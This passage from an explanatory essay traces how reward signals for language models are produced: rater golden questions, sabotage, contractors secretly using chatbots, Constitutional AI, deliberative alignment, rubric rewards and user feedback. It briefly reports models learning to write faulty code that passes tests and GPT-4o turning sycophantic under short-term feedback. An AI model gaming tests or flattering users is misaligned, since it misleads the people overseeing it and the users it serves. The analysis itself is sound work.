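Li and colleagues' raters had no policy to apply, so the results are weak evidence of how stable labels are under a long guide. They may even suggest that guides are especially powerful on such questions, because raters with no view of their own have little reason to resist a guide, while someone who firmly believes that a request is harmless may resist one that classifies it as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics with examples, separate scores for separate qualities, and an option to answer "cannot judge". GlobalLogic's raters had a similar option, skipping,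 until Google told them to stop using it.

### Golden questions

A developer or vendor can mix golden questions, tasks whose correct label it has already decided, into raters' work to catch those who are not trying. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose these questions and how well they work.

In one model, a rater judges some of the tasks carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If careful raters pick the better answer 90% of the time, and a rater judges 80% of the tasks carefully, the better answer wins 82% of comparisons. The reward gap between the two answers falls from 2.2 to about 1.5. This kind of carelessness weakens an instruction's effect but cannot reverse it, whereas non-experts can reverse it if the same confident tone misleads them all.

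Liu and colleagues propose choosing golden questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary tasks. They find them automatically by picking the pairs of answers for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. They tried this with 90 people, who had to choose the safer of two answers and could earn a bonus worth half their basic pay by getting both golden questions right. Half the group saw the questions unaltered, while the other half saw them with an added sentence saying which answer to select.

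People who passed the realistic questions chose the better answer on 92.2% of the other tasks, compared with 81.1% for people who failed them. With the added sentence, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The realistic questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, although the groups were small.

In one question with the added sentence, the gold label overrode the guide. The user wanted to make a former partner feel bad on social media. The general instruction was to choose the safer answer, but the added sentence told people to choose the one that recommended posting hurtful comments. Anyone who followed the general instruction lost the bonus.

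The test also shows the main weakness of golden questions. The researchers chose the other tasks partly because a reward model was over 90% sure of the answers, so they measured how well people handled fairly easy tasks. A rater could pass every golden question of this kind and still be unable to judge an answer about a rare heart condition. Harder golden questions would need a gold label from a specialist, and a developer with a specialist for every hard question may have less need for the other raters.

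Adding more golden questions helps only gradually, because raters can adjust their effort to the test. A careful rater who is almost certain to pass can put in a little less effort and still expect the bonus. Liu and colleagues calculate that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, so quadrupling the number cuts the loss by slightly more than half.

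A gold label reflects the standard of whoever set it. If a reward model selects a question and supplies its gold label, that standard comes from the raters whose judgements trained the model, perhaps years earlier and under a different guide. If those raters favoured confident mistakes, new raters could lose money for correcting them. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the questions a reward model picks, which would catch some of these errors.

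### Spam, sabotage and borrowed judgments

Checks matter because some raters cheat. In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported that Scale AI had struggled with spam from unqualified contributors on its projects for Google. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Scale's platform Outlier and complained that other workers "tried to cheat and scam the system". Labels chosen at random reflect no one's standard, so enough of them will weaken the effect of any instruction.

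Deliberate sabotage does more damage than random labelling. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. If 10% of labels came from saboteurs who recognised the better answer 90% of the time and chose the other one, the gap in the example above would fall from 2.2 to 1.5, as it would if 20% of labels were random. One saboteur is therefore unlikely to matter unless they supply most of the labels on a narrow subject.

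Cox's main finding is that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. One contractor said people were "let go for it all the time". Another shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of Cox's sources worked for the vendor Mercor. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

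Other contractors review this work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and unusually fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detection tools, which OpenAI's project documents call unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. Reviewers also may not tell the contractors they suspect what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

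These methods should work best on written criticism. A score from 1 to 7 has no vocabulary or punctuation to analyse, so a rater who writes the comments but takes the scores from a chatbot would be hard to catch. Golden questions may not help either. If the vendor has picked questions that are easy for a reward model, they will probably be easy for another AI model too, and a rater who relies on that model will look unusually careful.

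A contractor who gives a chatbot the full guide, the user's prompt and the answers may get a score that follows the guide more closely than a tired person's would. If the contractor gives it only the answers and asks which is better, the score reflects the chatbot's preferences, which come from its developer's specification, its raters and the rest of its training, and that developer may be a competitor. In both cases the dataset records the score as a human judgment, so OpenAI could not tell which labels came from a different model or what instructions that model had received.

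## How much of the reward still passes through contractors

Developers openly use AI models to judge other models' answers, although contractors on OpenAI's projects can lose their jobs for letting a chatbot do their rating. Developers also reward models for solving problems that a computer can mark. If most of the reward now comes from these sources, the leaked guides cover only a small part of what shapes a model, however faithfully raters follow them. This is probably the best reason to doubt that raters' instructions are the working specification. The strength of this objection depends on what replaces the guide in each case and who writes the replacement.

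### Judges that apply written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model gives two answers to the same request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These picks, known as AI feedback, train a reward model just as raters' preference labels do.

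The mathematics also stays the same, but the labels are now based on the list of principles, and a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anybody. The principles therefore pass the test of whether changing a text would change the reward.

In the original version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic used AI feedback only for harmlessness, while crowdworkers supplied the labels for helpfulness. When the two qualities conflicted, the reward came partly from written principles and partly from crowdworkers whom Anthropic had largely left to decide what "helpful" meant.

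Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the text directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank answers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude models produce some of that data by simulating chats. There is also evidence that a finished model retained the text. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. Nobody has linked a leaked raters' guide to a model so directly.

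For Claude, then, the published specification may be a large part of the working one. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and says it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with that document. Anthropic may fall short of this aim, and it also uses the constitution to ask Claude to comply with more specific guidelines.

Vendors also have their own guidance. Futurism describes leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors through a subsidiary to train models such as Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover subjects including medical advice, hate speech and violence. It isn't clear whether they applied to Claude.

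How an AI judge interprets the principles depends on its earlier training, which may have included contractors' labels. An old labelling guide could therefore still affect new models after the developer had stopped using it.

### Training a model to reason about policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, gives the safety policy to the model as well as to the judge. OpenAI shows a reasoning model a request, such as how to pick a lock, together with the relevant policy, and the model works through the policy in writing before it answers. A judge model then scores the results, and OpenAI keeps those that score well.

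OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores new answers against the policy, and these scores are the reward.

This process does not require raters to write or label any answers. The guides for InstructGPT and Llama 2 could have led raters to opposite answers about the lock. Here, the people who write the policy have to settle that question, so they largely determine the reward, apart from the judge's mistakes.

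This doesn't make the Model Spec the text that determines the reward, though. OpenAI used detailed content policies for separate categories of risk, and it acknowledges that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The text that determines the reward can therefore be confidential even when no contractor has seen it.

OpenAI says that deliberative alignment helps with unintended generalisation but is "not a complete solution". It also says that instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often require different techniques. So even where the method works well for dangerous requests, much of ChatGPT's tone may come from other sources, including projects like Lily.

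### Answers that a computer can mark

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it can run a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs no reward model or preference labels.

This reward depends only on the answer key or the tests, not on any text about good behaviour. Comments don't affect whether a program passes the tests, so NVIDIA's instruction to its raters about comments would have no effect here. The tests can also be a poor specification, as when Wen and colleagues' models learned to write faulty programs that passed.

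This kind of training can make a written instruction redundant, even if the instruction still describes the right behaviour. OpenAI says that the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but that its models now learn to do so naturally through reinforcement learning. Presumably, attempts that showed the work were more often correct.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, points out, however, that a pass-or-fail reward for the final answer contains no information about the reasoning behind it. A model that reaches the right number through a bad argument gets the same reward as one that reasons well. Some researchers have added rubrics that penalise bad steps, and one group found that combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

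### From a checklist to a reward

Many chatbot tasks, such as writing a financial analysis or advertising copy, have no answer key. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and translated from a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write strict, comprehensive criteria for grading such work. If these criteria determine the reward, contractors may now influence it through the rubrics they write rather than the labels they assign.

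Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, set out how a rubric becomes a reward. Each criterion has a weight, w. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets the criterion, and records c as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For a rubric with k criteria,

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

An answer that meets every criterion scores 1. A mathematics problem with an answer key is a special case with one criterion, that the answer matches the key. OpenAI's rule-based rewards used a similar weighted sum.

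Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake, or "pitfall", was worth 0.9. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for a question about taking two drugs together.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the drugs interact dangerously (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
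| Advises the user to ask a pharmacist (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language (optional) | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting a dose (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 |

Answer B doesn't mention the danger but earns the same reward as answer A. If the essential criterion had a weight of 2.0 instead of 1.0, A would score 0.74 and B 0.49. Choosing the weights is therefore also a policy decision. Whoever chose 1.0 decided, perhaps without noticing, that plain language and a referral can make up for a missing warning.

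In training, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm made the better-scoring answers in each group more likely. A developer who edits a criterion changes the reward the next time the judge applies that criterion, without waiting for new labels as they would after editing a raters' guide.

### Physicians' criteria and AI-written ones

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how models handle conversations about health, shows how detailed rubrics can be. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria. The criteria came from 262 physicians with experience of 60 countries. There are nearly ten criteria for every conversation, and the total is far more than a published specification could reasonably include.

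OpenAI released HealthBench to measure models, but its criteria can also be used to train them. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using different kinds of training signal, and set aside 1,000 other prompts for testing.

| Training signal | Score on the HealthBench test |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
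| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The human-written rubrics did much better than an AI judge with no criteria, but the AI-written rubrics did slightly better than the human-written ones when the model writing them had a reference answer. This weakens the argument that developers need contractors to write rubrics, though a difference of 1.1 points does not show that physicians write worse ones.

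Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is still crucial, because AI-written rubrics did worse without reference answers. This is fair, but experts could provide that guidance by writing one good answer and letting a model write the criteria. The instructions that mattered would then be the ones that tell experts how to write the answer.

In the main experiments, AI models wrote all the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over rewards based on an AI judge's overall score. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing on HealthBench, so the gain there may partly reflect the model learning what that judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but better evidence that the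 model learned something general.

The best method replaced the weighted sum with a single score from the judge, which read the whole rubric and decided how much each criterion should count. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights offered more control but could be brittle. A developer may therefore get better results by giving up some control over exactly what it rewards.

A single generic list of criteria for every prompt, such as whether the answer was concise and contained correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. Principles in a published specification are often about as general, so using them alone as a rubric would probably have the same weakness.

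### Contractors as authors

The feature carried by 凤凰网 follows a rubric writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work at Mercor after AI had automated much of Katya's content marketing work. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. Mercor suspended the project two days after Katya started and later cancelled it.

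Katya's next project was the more traditional work of judging real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The newer work has therefore not completely replaced the old. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that contractors sometimes write rubrics that developers use to teach and evaluate models. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors also apply rubrics themselves when they grade AI-written memos and legal briefs. Mercor told the magazine that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025.

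Writing a rubric gives contractors more influence than applying one, because their text may determine the reward. On its *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* page, which now directs applicants to jobs for designers and other creative professionals, Mercor tells them that "your standards and expertise become the rubric". In Coyne's terms, this treats contractors as sources of evidence about good work, but it would become extension if a guide told them what to value.

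In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses paying poets $150 an hour, and whether AI should learn the aesthetic standards of past eras instead of current ones. A poet who loves strict metre and one who finds it dated would write different rubrics for the same request. If the project's instructions do not address metre, Mercor's choice of poet determines whether the rubric rewards it.

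Outsiders know very little about the instructions that rubric writers receive, and the writers may lose access to them overnight. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), one contractor describes the Slack channel disappearing and the Google Docs locking without explanation.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a security breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

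The only description of the rubric rules comes from a personal blog, ajing (2026), which summarises other people's reports about the stolen files. According to the blog, a typical rubric had about four criteria, each either met or not met. Some criteria were "hurdles", and failing one reduced the score to zero. In the drug example, answer B would have scored zero if mentioning the danger had been a hurdle.

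This evidence is weak. It is second-hand, and the rules seem to come mainly from Mercor's own benchmark, so its clients may have used different ones. The rules are also mostly about form. They could require a doctor to write criteria that an answer either meets or fails, but leave the doctor to decide which medical facts are essential.

### When users' approval tipped the balance

Some of the reward comes from people who have seen no guide, rubric or specification. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it starts from the baseline principles in the Model Spec and teaches the model to apply them partly through signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In effect, users were interpreting a document that most of them had presumably never read. OpenAI said it had focused too much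 on short-term feedback.

A few days later, OpenAI published a fuller account, attributing the problem to a combination of changes rather than to the thumbs ratings alone. These included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

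An invented example shows how two changes that look harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer initially scores 1 point less than a frank one. Adding thumbs ratings gives it 0.6 points, so it still loses by 0.4. Halving the influence of the primary signal instead leaves it 0.5 behind. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

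In this case user feedback outweighed the published specification. It also outweighed raters' guidance if contractors' labels supplied much of OpenAI's primary reward signal. OpenAI has not said what that signal consisted of, and it could instead have come largely from AI judges.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had rated one answer in a week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 ratings that week, more than ten times the size of NVIDIA's whole preference dataset. But the ratings' influence depends on the weight OpenAI gave them.

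OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the company had not explicitly asked its hands-on testers to look for it. The testers who had doubts belonged to a group of model designers who, according to OpenAI, had "internalized the Model Spec". Knowing that published document may have helped them notice a problem that the measurements missed.

OpenAI first reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, then restored the earlier model. It also promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release, and to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighing long-term satisfaction may discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but part of the reward would still depend on users' reactions instead of a written standard.

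### What is known about the proportions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how much of their models' reward comes from each source, though OpenAI and Google name some of the sources.

In its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, including synthetic text and prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. It does not break down that total or say whether people or AI models supplied the preferences. The model's system card has a section on crowd workers, so people evidently still have some role. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists public and private datasets and synthetic data, without giving the share of each.

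Coyne, writing in 2026, still calls RLHF the dominant way to fine-tune models on human preferences. That is a reasonable description of the published field, but it does not show how much of the reward at a particular company passes through contractors. AI companies spend billions of dollars on professional criteria, which shows that they still value human judgment. But spending is an unreliable measure of the contractors' share, because an expert's hour costs much more than running a program's tests. Counting contractors' hours or labels may greatly understate their influence, since one rubric can be used to score thousands of answers.

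Even a full breakdown of the reward would leave some behaviour unexplained, because system prompts also affect how a model responds. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 responded less well than before to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by updating the claude.ai system prompt while it worked on a training fix.

The proportions on a particular subject can matter more than an overall figure, as OpenAI's refusal labels showed. Even if mathematics and code made up 90% of a model's reinforcement learning (an invented figure), contractors' instructions could determine almost everything that training rewards in conversations about grief. The available evidence suggests these instructions matter least for problems with checkable answers and more for tone and open-ended advice. On dangerous requests, AI judges can apply a developer's policies directly, but no company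 has published enough to show how often AI judges have replaced people.
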